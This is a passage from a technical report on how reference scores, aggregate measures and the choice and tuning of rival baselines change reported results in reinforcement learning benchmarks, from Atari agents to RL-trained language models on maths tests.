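The dueling network leads double DQN by 66 percentage points in the first column and trails it by 177 in the second. Its raw deficit in Video Pinball is 211,732 points in both columns, but dividing that deficit by 17,667.9 lowers its mean by 21 percentage points, while dividing it by 1,411 lowers its mean by 263. The other 56 games together put it 87 percentage points ahead. Double DQN comes first if the random score is above about 13,400, as it is with the 15,721 points that Toromanoff and colleagues measured for random play (own calculations).

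In a footnote to their draft, Wang and colleagues explain that human scores in this game are lower than a random agent's, which makes the percentage invalid. They add that the change affects the means but not the medians. The explanation fits their tests with human starts, where the tester scored 15,641.1 and random play 20,452.0, but not the no-op tests, where the tester narrowly beat random play. They still used 0 for both sets of tests.

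Leaving the human-starts references unchanged would have widened the dueling network's lead over double DQN. The gap there is negative, so the best agent gets the worst normalised score (−7,221% for double DQN and −1,882% for the dueling network). With those scores included, the mean would be 165% for double DQN and 298% for the dueling network, instead of the published 332.9% and 343.8% (own calculations). Wang and colleagues' repair therefore favours their own algorithm in one set of tests and double DQN in the other, which is evidence that they did not choose it for the result.

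Setting the random score to 0 is still arbitrary, but the mean without this change is no better, because a gap of 1,411 points is almost meaningless as a measure of skill in a game where agents score hundreds of thousands. Leaving out Video Pinball gives means of 370% for the dueling network and 281% for double DQN (own calculation), which supports the published order.

### The median

Other aggregates limit how much a single game can affect the result. The table repeats the comparison with four of them, using Wang and colleagues' normalised scores for no-op starts. The paper doesn't list separate runs, so the interquartile mean is calculated from the 57 game scores after dropping the 14 highest and 14 lowest. Apart from the published means and medians, the figures are my own calculations.

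| Aggregate | Double DQN | Dueling network | Effect of the listed Video Pinball score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 307% | 373% | Reverses the order |
| Median | 118% | 151% | None |
| Mean of scores capped at 100% | 74% | 81% | None |
| Interquartile mean | 136% | 201% | None |

The size of the Video Pinball scores does not affect the median because both algorithms score far above it in that game with either reference. With 57 games, the median is the 29th score in order of size. That score comes from Pong for double DQN and from Kung-Fu Master for the dueling network, so the published medians compare the algorithms' results in two different games.

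The references still determine which game is in the middle and what its score is. If Wang and colleagues had used the original DQN paper's human score of 9.3 for Pong instead of 14.6, double DQN's middle game would have been Kung-Fu Master, giving it a median of 131%. The dueling network's median would have stayed at 151%, so its lead would have fallen from 34 percentage points to 20 (own calculation).

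The median has other weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the tasks without lowering its median score. Fan warns that researchers can raise an algorithm's median by tuning its settings for the games where its score is near the median.

The median also varies a great deal between experiments. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs. They estimated that it would take about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement in the median, and about 100 runs for a 10% improvement. With few runs, the median also tends to be biased. For the algorithm SPR, the typical median from 5 runs differed by 0.03 from the median from 100 runs. That difference is over a third of SPR's average advantage of 0.08 over another algorithm, DrQ(ε).

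### Caps and the optimality gap

Double DQN scores either 20,814% or 1,754% in Video Pinball, depending on which random score is used. A cap at 100% reduces both to 100%, so the choice of random score no longer matters for this result. Below the cap, each raw point still has the weight 1/(t − r).

In a capped mean, the target sets both the weight of each point and the score beyond which further points add nothing to the mean. In the example with two games, gaps of 4 and 10 give A capped scores of 0.5 and 1, and B scores of 1 and 0.6, so B leads by 0.80 to 0.75. Gaps of 10 and 10 put A ahead by 0.60 to 0.50. Gaps of 2 and 6 give both algorithms a mean of 1, so they tie (own calculations).

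A claim to have beaten the target in every game is more sensitive to small changes in the reference scores than the capped mean is. Agent57's narrowest win over the human tester was in Skiing, where it scored −4,202.6 and the tester −4,336.9. If the tester had scored 150 points more, Agent57 would no longer have beaten the tester in all 57 games, but its capped mean would have fallen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point (own calculation).

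Agarwal and colleagues recommend the optimality gap as a robust alternative to the mean. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a threshold γ, so lower is better. A run with normalised score z falls short by γ − z if z is below γ, and by 0 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues use γ = 1, assuming that improvements beyond this threshold matter little.

When the threshold γ is 1 and no scores are negative, the optimality gap is 1 minus the capped mean, so it depends on the references in the same way as that mean. Setting γ to 2 produces the same ranking as doubling every reference gap and keeping γ at 1, so the threshold acts as a second target reference.

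The two measures differ for agents that do worse than random play, because Agent57's capped score turns negative results into 0 while the optimality gap counts them in full. MuZero scored −29,968 in Skiing, a human-normalised score of −101% and a shortfall of 201 percentage points. Its optimality gap over the 57 games is about 12.0%, whereas subtracting its capped mean of 89.9% from 100% gives 10.1% (own calculations from Fan's table). In games like Skiing, where the agent does worse than random play, the shortfall grows without limit as the reference gap shrinks.

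### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the run scores from all tasks. Every score in that half affects the result directly, whereas a median depends on the scores of at most two tasks and on the order of the others. In their experiments, detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

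The interquartile mean is also less sensitive to changes in the reference. Changing the tester's score in Pong from 14.6 to 9.3 raises it by 0.7 percentage points for both double DQN and the dueling network, so the dueling network's lead stays at 65 points. On the median, the same change reduced that network's lead by 14 points (own calculations).

Within the middle half, however, the interquartile mean is an ordinary mean and weights each raw point by 1/(t − r). The references also decide which runs belong to the middle half, and this can reverse an order too. Suppose that two algorithms play four games once each, with these normalised scores:

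| Game | A | B | A with a new reference in game 2 | B with a new reference in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

B is ahead at first because it wins game 2. Shrinking that game's reference gap to a tenth of its size multiplies both scores in the game by ten, which pushes them into the top quarter that the interquartile mean discards. Game 4, a tie, replaces game 2 in the middle half, so A's win in game 3 puts A ahead (own example). In an ordinary mean, the same change would have multiplied game 2's weight by ten instead of removing it.

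### Score distributions

A score distribution avoids reducing the results to one number. For every threshold τ, it shows the fraction of runs with a normalised score above τ. Agarwal and colleagues define it for M tasks with N runs each as

F(τ) = (1/MN) × (number of runs with z > τ).

Each run contributes at most 1/(MN) to the height of the curve at any point, no matter how extreme its score. With 57 games and five runs per game, this limit is 0.35 percentage points.

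A small reference gap therefore can't give a game extra height, but it does shift the game's runs along the horizontal axis. The condition z > τ is the same as

a > r + τ(t − r).

At τ = 0 the condition becomes a > r, so the curve's height is the fraction of runs that beat the zero reference, whatever the target. At τ = 1 it becomes a > t, so the height is the fraction that beat the target and doesn't depend on the zero reference. At any other τ, the height depends on both. A reader who distrusts the random scores but accepts the human ones can still rely on the height at τ = 1.

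If one algorithm's curve lies on or above another's everywhere, its mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap are all at least as good. That ranking doesn't depend on the choice of aggregate, but it can change with the reference. In the example with two games, gaps of 2 and 5 give A scores of 1.0 and 2.0, and B scores of 2.0 and 1.2, so B's curve is never below A's. With gaps of 4 and 6, A scores 0.5 and 1.67, B scores 1.0 on both games, and the curves cross (own example).

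In practice, the curves often cross. Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN, an algorithm that predicts the range of possible rewards, seems better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above, but worse below 2. On the human scale, more IQN runs score over twice the tester's level, while more Rainbow runs reach lower thresholds. Which algorithm looks better in a single number depends on which part of the curve that number summarises.

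### The order changes with the aggregate

Agarwal and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 55 Atari games after 200 million frames of training, using the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap of human-normalised scores. The algorithms' ranking depended on the aggregate and differed, for instance, between the median and the interquartile mean. Newer algorithms tended to do better on these two aggregates, but their optimality gaps suggested they did worse in games where agents remain below human level.

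Some of the differences were too uncertain to rank the algorithms. The developers of the M-IQN algorithm had claimed a better median than Rainbow's, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. The means of M-IQN and DreamerV2 were also misleading, because a few games like James Bond dominated them. In that game, the tester beat random play by only 274 points, and both algorithms had normalised scores above 50.

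Fan's table of three well-known agents shows an even clearer reversal. The means and medians below are Fan's, and the capped means are calculated here from Fan's scores for each game.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean of scores capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI-H3 | 9,621% | 1,146% | 94.3% |
| MuZero | 4,996% | 2,041% | 89.9% |
| Agent57 | 4,764% | 1,933% | 100.0% |

GDI-H3, MuZero and Agent57 each come first on one of the three measures, second on another and third on the remaining one. GDI-H3 leads on the mean, 41% of which comes from James Bond, where it scored 226,717% of human performance. MuZero leads on the median because its mid-range results are strong and its failures in six games don't affect the median. Those failures put it last on the capped mean. Agent57 leads on the capped mean because it beat the human tester in every game.

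Fan also sets the random score in Video Pinball to 0. Using Wang and colleagues' 16,256.9 instead would raise all three means by about 1,100 percentage points, but it would leave their order unchanged and change the differences between them by less than 17 percentage points (own calculations). All three agents scored between 978,000 and 993,000 in that game, so even a very large weight on it has little effect on those differences. Double DQN and the dueling network were more than 200,000 points apart in the same game, and the same reference reversed the order of their means.

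## Choosing the rival that an improvement is measured against

Even when the reference scores are sound, a new algorithm can seem like a large improvement because its rival did badly. Researchers may have trained the rival too briefly, given it unsuitable settings or taken its score from a test with different rules.

If the rival's raw score is e points too low, the difference between the two normalised scores is too large by e divided by the reference gap. The relative gain can grow even faster, because once the rival beats the human, the divisor is the rival's own gain over random play, which is also too low. Suppose, for illustration, that random play scores 0, a human 50, the rival 100 and the new agent 120. The difference is 40 percentage points of human-normalised score, and the relative gain is 20%. If poor training holds the rival to 80, the difference doubles to 80 points and the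 relative gain rises to 50%.

### The dueling network's retrained rival

Wang and colleagues compared their dueling network with two versions of double DQN, the one its developers had published and one that Wang and colleagues trained themselves. They trained their own because the dueling agent differed from the published one both in architecture and in using gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update. The retrained double DQN had the same clipping and a larger layer, to give it roughly as many adjustable parameters as the dueling network.

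The table gives human-normalised scores over 57 games in per cent. The last two rows are own calculations, in percentage points.

| Agent | No-op mean | No-op median | Human-starts mean | Human-starts median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 373.1 | 151.5 | 343.8 | 117.1 |
| Double DQN, retrained | 341.2 | 132.6 | 302.8 | 114.1 |
| Double DQN, published | 307.3 | 117.8 | 332.9 | 110.9 |
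| Lead over the retrained version | 31.9 | 18.9 | 41.0 | 3.0 |
| Lead over the published version | 65.8 | 33.7 | 10.9 | 6.2 |

Retraining raised double DQN's mean score under no-op starts by 33.9 points, which cut the dueling network's lead from 65.8 points to 31.9. More than half of the original lead therefore came from changes that could also be made to double DQN. Wang and colleagues found that gradient clipping accounted for most of the retrained version's improvement.

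With human starts, retraining lowered double DQN's mean by 30.1 points, which increased the dueling network's lead from 10.9 points to 41.0. Double DQN's median rose slightly, so its scores probably fell in a few games with very high normalised scores rather than across the suite. Compared with the better of the original and retrained double DQN results, the dueling network's mean is 31.9 points higher with no-op starts and 10.9 points higher with human starts.

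Comparing the dueling network with the retrained version shows how much the dueling architecture adds. Gains over the published version also include the effect of clipping, so they measure how much the whole package improves on what was available before. Wang and colleagues' chart of gains in each game uses the published version. The dueling network won 46 of the 57 games against that version and 43 against the retrained one.

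The strongest agent from Wang and colleagues, a dueling network with prioritised replay, reached a no-op mean of 591.9%, compared with 434.6% for double DQN with prioritised replay. They used gradient clipping for the new agent and roughly retuned its learning rate and clipping on nine games, but they list no prioritised double DQN with the same clipping. We therefore can't tell how much of the 157-point lead comes from the architecture.

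### Rainbow under stricter rules

A published score can also be too high for a fair comparison if it comes from an easier test. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules they used for random play, which build on proposals by Machado and colleagues. They also gave the agent no signal when it lost a life, and they averaged its score over 100 consecutive training episodes. The original Rainbow paper had instead reported the score of the best version of the agent found during training.

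With the same amount of training and the same 30-minute limit, the change of rules lowered Rainbow's record-normalised median from 4.20% to 2.61% and its mean from 24.10% to 17.09%. The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, compared with a 1.8-point difference between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules. The change of rules therefore affected the median almost as much as the six improvements to DQN that Rainbow combines.

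A new agent can look worse than its rival if it is tested under stricter conditions and the rival's score is taken from an earlier paper. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 2.81% with the 30-minute limit, which is 1.39 points below Rainbow's published median but 0.20 points above the retrained Rainbow's. Its mean is 3.9 points below the published Rainbow's and 3.1 points above the retrained Rainbow's (own calculations).

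The 0.20-point lead on the median is uncertain. Toromanoff and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per game for the full suite. They repeated 14 games five times, and the standard deviation of the median between those runs was also about 0.2 points.

### SimPLe and a Rainbow that learns more often

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the next images of an Atari game and then practises in its own simulation. SimPLe had 100,000 interactions with each real game, or about two hours of play. Kaiser and colleagues reported that it learned faster than Rainbow and PPO on nearly all the games, and more than ten times as fast on a few. It also outperformed both rivals when they had twice as many interactions.

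Rainbow's standard settings suit a training run much longer than 100,000 interactions. Its developers trained it for 50 million interactions per game, 500 times as many. With these settings, learning starts after 20,000 interactions, and Rainbow then makes one update for every four interactions. A budget of 100,000 interactions therefore allows only 20,000 updates (own calculation).

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, changed Rainbow so that it began learning after 1,600 interactions, updated after every interaction and looked 20 steps ahead instead of 3 when estimating the value of an action. It therefore made about 98,400 updates, nearly five times as many as without the changes (own calculation). By their count, it learned from 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe used 15.2 million samples from its simulation.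 They had not tuned the algorithm exhaustively and expected more tuning to make it more efficient.

This version, later known as Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), outscored SimPLe in a like-for-like comparison with less computation, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021). Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, reached a similar conclusion with another modified Rainbow, OTRainbow. SimPLe's developers had found its largest advantage in Freeway, where it was ten times as data-efficient as their Rainbow. Kielak attributed the improvement to more network updates, not to the learned simulation. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, describe both modified Rainbows' scores as comparable or superior to SimPLe's.

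SimPLe's raw scores stayed the same throughout. It learned to play from two hours of experience, but the case for learning a simulation depended on how well an ordinary agent could do with the same experience. Computation also matters to that case, and Kielak reports that SimPLe needed more than three weeks to train on 100,000 interactions.

### CURL, SUNRISE and the best of several scores

DER then became the rival for CURL, an agent from 2020. CURL's developers evaluated their agent ten times during training and reported the highest score, which beat DER's on the 26 games of the Atari 100k suite. The lead disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way.

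Taking the maximum of several evaluations raises an agent's score even if the agent doesn't improve. If its scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the highest of ten will be about 115 on average (own calculation, assuming independent, normally distributed scores). An identical rival evaluated once would average 100.

The developers of SUNRISE, another agent for the same suite, chose the best of eight configurations separately for each game, with three runs per configuration. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER, using eight configurations that differed only in a setting that had no effect on the agent, so any increase in score came from selecting lucky runs. This selection explained much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER.

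Rerunning a rival also involves choices that can change its score. Agarwal and colleagues set DER to look 10 steps ahead instead of the original 20, to match newer agents. In the released code for DrQ, another rival, the agent took a random action 5% of the time during tests instead of the standard 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treated DrQ with standard settings as a separate agent, called DrQ(ε).

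### Language models before and after training

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. For example, a model may earn a reward for solving a maths problem if a program finds that its final answer is correct. The rival is usually the same model before this training, often a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Accuracy already runs from 0 to 100%, so papers subtract the earlier score from the later one and report the gain in percentage points. Any error in the earlier score changes the reported gain by the same amount.

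Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked seven popular papers. Most of these papers gave scores for the models before RL training that were well below those reported by the models' developers or measured in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the model's score after RL training was lower than its score before training when that earlier score was measured properly.

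One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had drawn attention because Qwen2.5-Math-7B seemed to improve on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, even when trained with random rewards. The paper put the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning at about 49%, but Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The table shows how the higher base score would change the gains (the last column is this report's own calculation).

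| What earned a reward in training | Reported gain, points | Gain over a base score of 64.3%, points |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own most frequent answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.6 | about 9 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Chance | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The required answer format | 16.4 | about 1 |

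The last column combines scores from two tests, and a better test might have raised the trained models' scores too. But the model trained on correct answers scored about 78% in *Spurious Rewards*, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured between 76.5% and 79.4% for three other models trained with reinforcement learning from the same base. This suggests the discrepancy lies mainly in the base score. Only testing the same trained and untrained models under the same conditions could settle this, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score.

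They acknowledge that some of their comparisons are not fully fair, because the untrained model saw worked examples in its prompt and the trained model did not. They think a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

The gains from spurious rewards often failed to appear in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, possibly because Qwen models had already seen some of the test problems. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It produced the correct final answer for 58.0% of the problems, but for none of those in AIME 2025, a newer competition. A small Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%. Training that only helps a model reproduce remembered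 answers could raise its score without improving its reasoning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, also attribute conflicting results like these to how well a model already suits the task.

### Retesting both models

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested trained and untrained models under the same rules, running each model ten times on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems. Several small models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 28.7%. Tu and colleagues independently tested three of the trained models, averaging their scores over 32 attempts at each problem.

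| Trained model | Published score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Lead over the untrained model in that test | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 1.0 points | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 6.0 points | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 38.5% |

Subtracting the untrained model's retested score from Open-RS3's published score would give a gain of 18.0 points instead of 1.0 (own calculation). Both retests put Open-RS3 about 16 points below its published score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for Open-RS3 or STILL-3 across their benchmarks, but a robust one for DeepScaleR. Retesting doesn't always lower a score. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a larger model, scored 51.6% in Tu and colleagues' test, compared with its published 50.0%.

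Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the base models that researchers started from, but the size of the gain depends on the rival. On MATH-500, Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4%, which is 15.1 points more than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 3.5 points less than the instruction-tuned version (82.9%), which the base model's developers had trained further to follow requests. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, beat its base model by 19.3 points and the instruction-tuned version of that model by 6.8 points (own calculations).

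The base model is the right baseline for measuring what a training run added. To judge whether the training method is worth using, readers also need a comparison with the instruction-tuned model that was already available.

### Why untrained models score too low

A base model continues text plausibly, which may not mean answering the question correctly. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that gave a wrong option and then explained why that option was wrong, as a textbook might. A program that reads only the first option would count this as a mistake.

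Many maths tests are scored by looking for the final answer inside a box, a standard piece of mathematical typesetting. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) examined a model whose accuracy on 5,000 maths problems rose by 34.8 points after reinforcement learning. The share of its answers in a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. They attribute 33.1 of the 34.8 points, or 95%, to the larger number of boxed answers.

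This doesn't prove that the model had solved the other problems before training. If its unboxed answers were as accurate as its boxed ones, grading every answer correctly would have shown a gain of only about 1.5 points (own calculation). If nearly all the unboxed answers were wrong, most of the 34.8 points could be a real improvement. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the answers, so we can't tell from their data which is true.

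They also describe a comparison that used the wrong saved version of the model as the rival. With the correct version, the gain on AIME 2025 fell from 40.00 points to 1.46, while on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a loss of 0.78 points became a gain of 9.47.

The number of attempts can also differ. Some papers count a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, a measure called pass@k, but allow the untrained model fewer attempts than the trained one. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it scores 30% with one attempt and 83% with five (own calculation). Comparing the untrained model's score with one attempt to the trained model's score with five would show a large gain even if training had changed nothing.

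A model may also decline to answer, which usually counts as a failure. On a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with a version trained for reasoning. The instruction-tuned model left 1,136 questions unanswered, and the reasoning version left 103. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. The score across all questions could still improve, because the reasoning version attempted so many more.

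Other settings affect the score without changing the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and found that scores differed by up to 15 percentage points. Running the same test on different computer clusters changed a model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. A low limit on answer length cut off long solutions before they reached a result.

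Using identical settings for both models doesn't solve this problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do best with the conversation format used in their training, whereas some base models may do better without it. They therefore recommend finding good settings for each model separately and keeping them fixed across all tests.

### The cost of tuning rivals

Researchers can reasonably defend using untuned rivals, since tuning all of them can take more computing time than developing the new algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Testing eight configurations of each of five rivals this way would take over 40,000 days, or about 110 years (own calculation).

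A smaller search takes much less computation. Toromanoff and colleagues tried four values of one Rainbow-IQN setting on five games, which took 20 training runs of slightly under a week each. They then excluded those five games when choosing games for repeated runs, so the later comparison did not include any games used for tuning. But they left the same setting at its published value for Rainbow. To tune both algorithms equally, they would have needed another 20 runs for Rainbow.

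An equal tuning budget means the same number of trials for each method, not the same settings. Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for the dueling network but kept the old one for double DQN, because a lower rate could make double DQN worse. Comparing methods at a shared setting can be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the higher learning rate widened ANO's lead over PPO in interquartile mean from 0.011 to 0.505 (own calculations). ANO's tolerance of different learning rates is useful, but the 0.505 lead greatly overstates its advantage over a well-tuned PPO.

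Some rivals need little tuning to become much stronger. DER differs from Rainbow in only three settings, all obvious changes for an agent with much less experience to learn from. For language models, choosing a better temperature or prompt requires no training. The defence that retuning a rival takes too many resources is therefore weakest when the new task differs most from the one the rival was designed for, and when retesting takes little compute.

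Researchers can also share training runs. Agarwal and colleagues published 100 runs per game for each of six algorithms on Atari 100k, so later papers that follow the same protocol can compare against these rivals without retraining them. Retraining a rival five times on each of the 26 games would take 16 to 27 days on one processor, at three to five hours per run (own calculation).

### Minimum conditions for a fair comparison

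The new algorithm and its rival should at least have the same test rules, amount of experience and number of tuning trials. The test rules include the number of attempts, how a program reads the answers and which training checkpoint is scored. If the claim involves a limit on computation, that limit should be the same for both. For language models, Tu and colleagues ask for accuracy curves over a range of attempts, to show whether the trained model keeps its lead when both models have more attempts.

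Rerunning the rival is the most reliable way to ensure equal conditions, but it lets the new algorithm's developers control both sides of the comparison, and they have little incentive to find the rival's best settings. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists rescoring competitors as a potential pitfall, along with selective choices of competitors and benchmarks. Publishing the rerun score next to the rival's original score, as Wang and colleagues did, lets readers check whether the rival did worse in the rerun. If it did, the paper should explain the difference or use the original score, provided the original test followed the same rules.

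A few reruns of the rival may still give a poor picture of its performance. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times to swing a pendulum upright, and about 30% of the runs failed. At that rate, at least three of five runs would fail 16% of the time, making the median run a failure. If two teams each trained the same PPO agent five times, one team's median run would fail and the other's succeed about 27% of the time (own calculations). Either team could mistake this for a large difference between algorithms.

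A paper should give a confidence interval for the difference between the two algorithms, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.50 and another 0.58, each with an interval of plus or minus 0.05. The intervals overlap between 0.53 and 0.55, but if the errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.15, which excludes zero.

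Agarwal and colleagues calculated such intervals for the median on Atari 100k with five runs per game. DrQ(ε)'s lead over DER was between 0.01 and 0.21, while SPR's lead over DrQ was between −0.09 and 0.18. The second interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which algorithm is better, or that they are equally good. SPR's lead over DER was also not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it.

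An interval computed from repeated runs reflects only the randomness that varies between those runs. Across ten runs of each model on AIME 2024, the intervals for the lead over the untrained model are about −3 to 5 points for Open-RS3, 1 to 11 for STILL-3, and 3 to 14 for DeepScaleR (own calculations). STILL-3's interval excludes zero, but every run used the same 30 problems, so the interval doesn't account for the choice of problems. On AIME 2025, STILL-3's lead shrank to 1.7 points, while DeepScaleR's was still 8.0.

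## Measures that use the compared algorithms themselves as the reference

Researchers can score algorithms only against one another, without using random play, a human tester or a trained expert as a reference. With most such measures, how two algorithms compare depends on which other algorithms are included.

### Inter-algorithm normalisation

Bellemare and colleagues also tried their formula with the lowest and highest scores among the competing algorithms as the references. An algorithm with score s in a game gets

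z = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

The worst algorithm in each game gets 0 and the best gets 1, so no single game can dominate the mean as Zaxxon did. With only two algorithms, the winner of each game gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so each algorithm's mean is the share of games it won.

The scale doesn't show how well the best algorithm plays. In Venture, BASS scored 66.0 points and the other four learners scored 0.0. BASS therefore gets 1.0, although none of the five came close to human performance and a single point would have given it the same score. In Pong, BASS gets 1.0 for an average of −19.0, while LSH and RAM get 0 for −19.9, so the whole scale covers less than one rally per game. All five lose almost every rally. Bellemare and colleagues recommend using this normalisation only alongside others.

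The weakest algorithm in the comparison also affects the others' scores. Jordan and colleagues point out that adding a terrible algorithm, such as one that repeats a single action, pushes all the other scores towards 1. Bellemare and colleagues' scores in two games show how this can change a ranking (means calculated for this report).

| Algorithm | Battle Zone | Gravitar | Mean with DISCO included | Mean without DISCO |
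|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 15,819.7 | 387.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BASS | 12,750.8 | 251.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Basic | 15,534.3 | 185.3 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LSH | 14,548.1 | 105.9 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| DISCO | 0.0 | 197.4 | 0.16 | – |

Leaving out DISCO moves BASS from second place to last. DISCO scored 0 in Battle Zone, so with DISCO included, the reference gap there is 15,819.7 points and BASS gets a normalised score of 0.81. Without DISCO, BASS has the lowest score, so the gap shrinks to 3,068.9 points and BASS's normalised score falls to 0. The normalised scores in Gravitar don't change, because DISCO was neither best nor worst there.

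### Performance percentiles

Jordan and colleagues wanted a scale on which equal steps are equally hard to achieve. Their performance percentile replaces a raw score with the share of another algorithm's training runs that did no better. For a score x and a reference algorithm k,

F_k(x) = share of k's runs that scored x or less.

Suppose k's five runs in some environment scored 10, 20, 30, 100 and 200. Scores of 30 and 90 both become 0.6, because none of k's runs scored between them. A score of 100 becomes 0.8. Jordan and colleagues interpret the percentile as a measure of difficulty, meaning how lucky k would have to be to do as well. An algorithm's result is the average percentile of its runs, so two runs of 25 and 150 would give (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. An algorithm measured against itself gets about 0.5.

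This average is also the probability that a random run of the algorithm does at least as well as a random run of k (own derivation). Jordan and colleagues reject that probability for normalising scores because it ignores the size of a difference. For example, an algorithm that always scores 1.0 beats one that always scores 0.99 with probability 1. But the average percentile is also 1 here, so their measure has the same flaw when there is only one reference algorithm. Using several reference algorithms reduces the flaw somewhat, because an algorithm with a large lead over one of them is more likely to beat results from the others as well.

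The next step is to decide how much each reference algorithm and each environment should count. Jordan and colleagues set these weights through a game between two players. One player picks an algorithm and wants a high percentile. The opponent picks an environment and a reference algorithm, and wants a low one. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing how often they make each choice. The opponent's frequencies become the weights q, and algorithm i's final score is

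y_i = Σ_j Σ_k q_jk × (average percentile of i against k in environment j).

Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons between runs in environment 1, and B beats A in 70% of those in environment 2.

| Opponent's choice | A's percentile | B's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1, A as reference | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Environment 1, B as reference | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2, A as reference | 0.5 | 0.7 |
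| Environment 2, B as reference | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.55 and B 0.45. Adding a near-copy of environment 1 would widen A's lead to 0.60 against 0.40. In equilibrium, the opponent chooses environment 1 with A as the reference a third of the time, and environment 2 with B as the reference the rest of the time. Both algorithms then score 0.37. A near-copy of environment 1 would not change these scores, since the opponent would split that third between the two versions (own example).

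The game also prevents terrible algorithms from distorting the scores, because the opponent has no reason to choose a reference that every other algorithm beats. A strong new algorithm can still distort them. If an algorithm C won every comparison with A and B, the opponent would always choose C as the reference. A and B would both score 0, and the measure would no longer distinguish them (own example). Jordan and colleagues calculate their weights with a related method called α-Rank, which works out how often each choice would be in use if the players kept switching to better ones. Those weights also depend on which algorithms are included.

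### Eleven algorithms and 1.65 million training runs

Jordan and colleagues tested the method on 11 algorithms in 15 simple environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times in each environment, or 1.65 million runs in total. They drew most settings at random for every run because they wanted to find out which algorithms work well without tuning.

| Algorithm | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
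|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 0.462 | 0.390–0.554 | 1–2 |
| Q-Parl2 | 0.437 | 0.378–0.563 | 1–2 |
| AC-Parl2 | 0.158 | 0.077–0.313 | 3–11 |
| The other eight | 0.051–0.093 | 0.017–0.228 (lowest to highest limit) | 3–11 |

The intervals separate the top two algorithms from the other nine but separate no other pairs, so they settle only 18 of the 55 possible comparisons (own count). PPO came last, but this is weak evidence about a well-tuned PPO, since all the algorithms performed nearly optimally with good settings. The top two did better mainly because they rarely failed badly. Both use Parl2, a method that automatically adjusts the size of each learning step.

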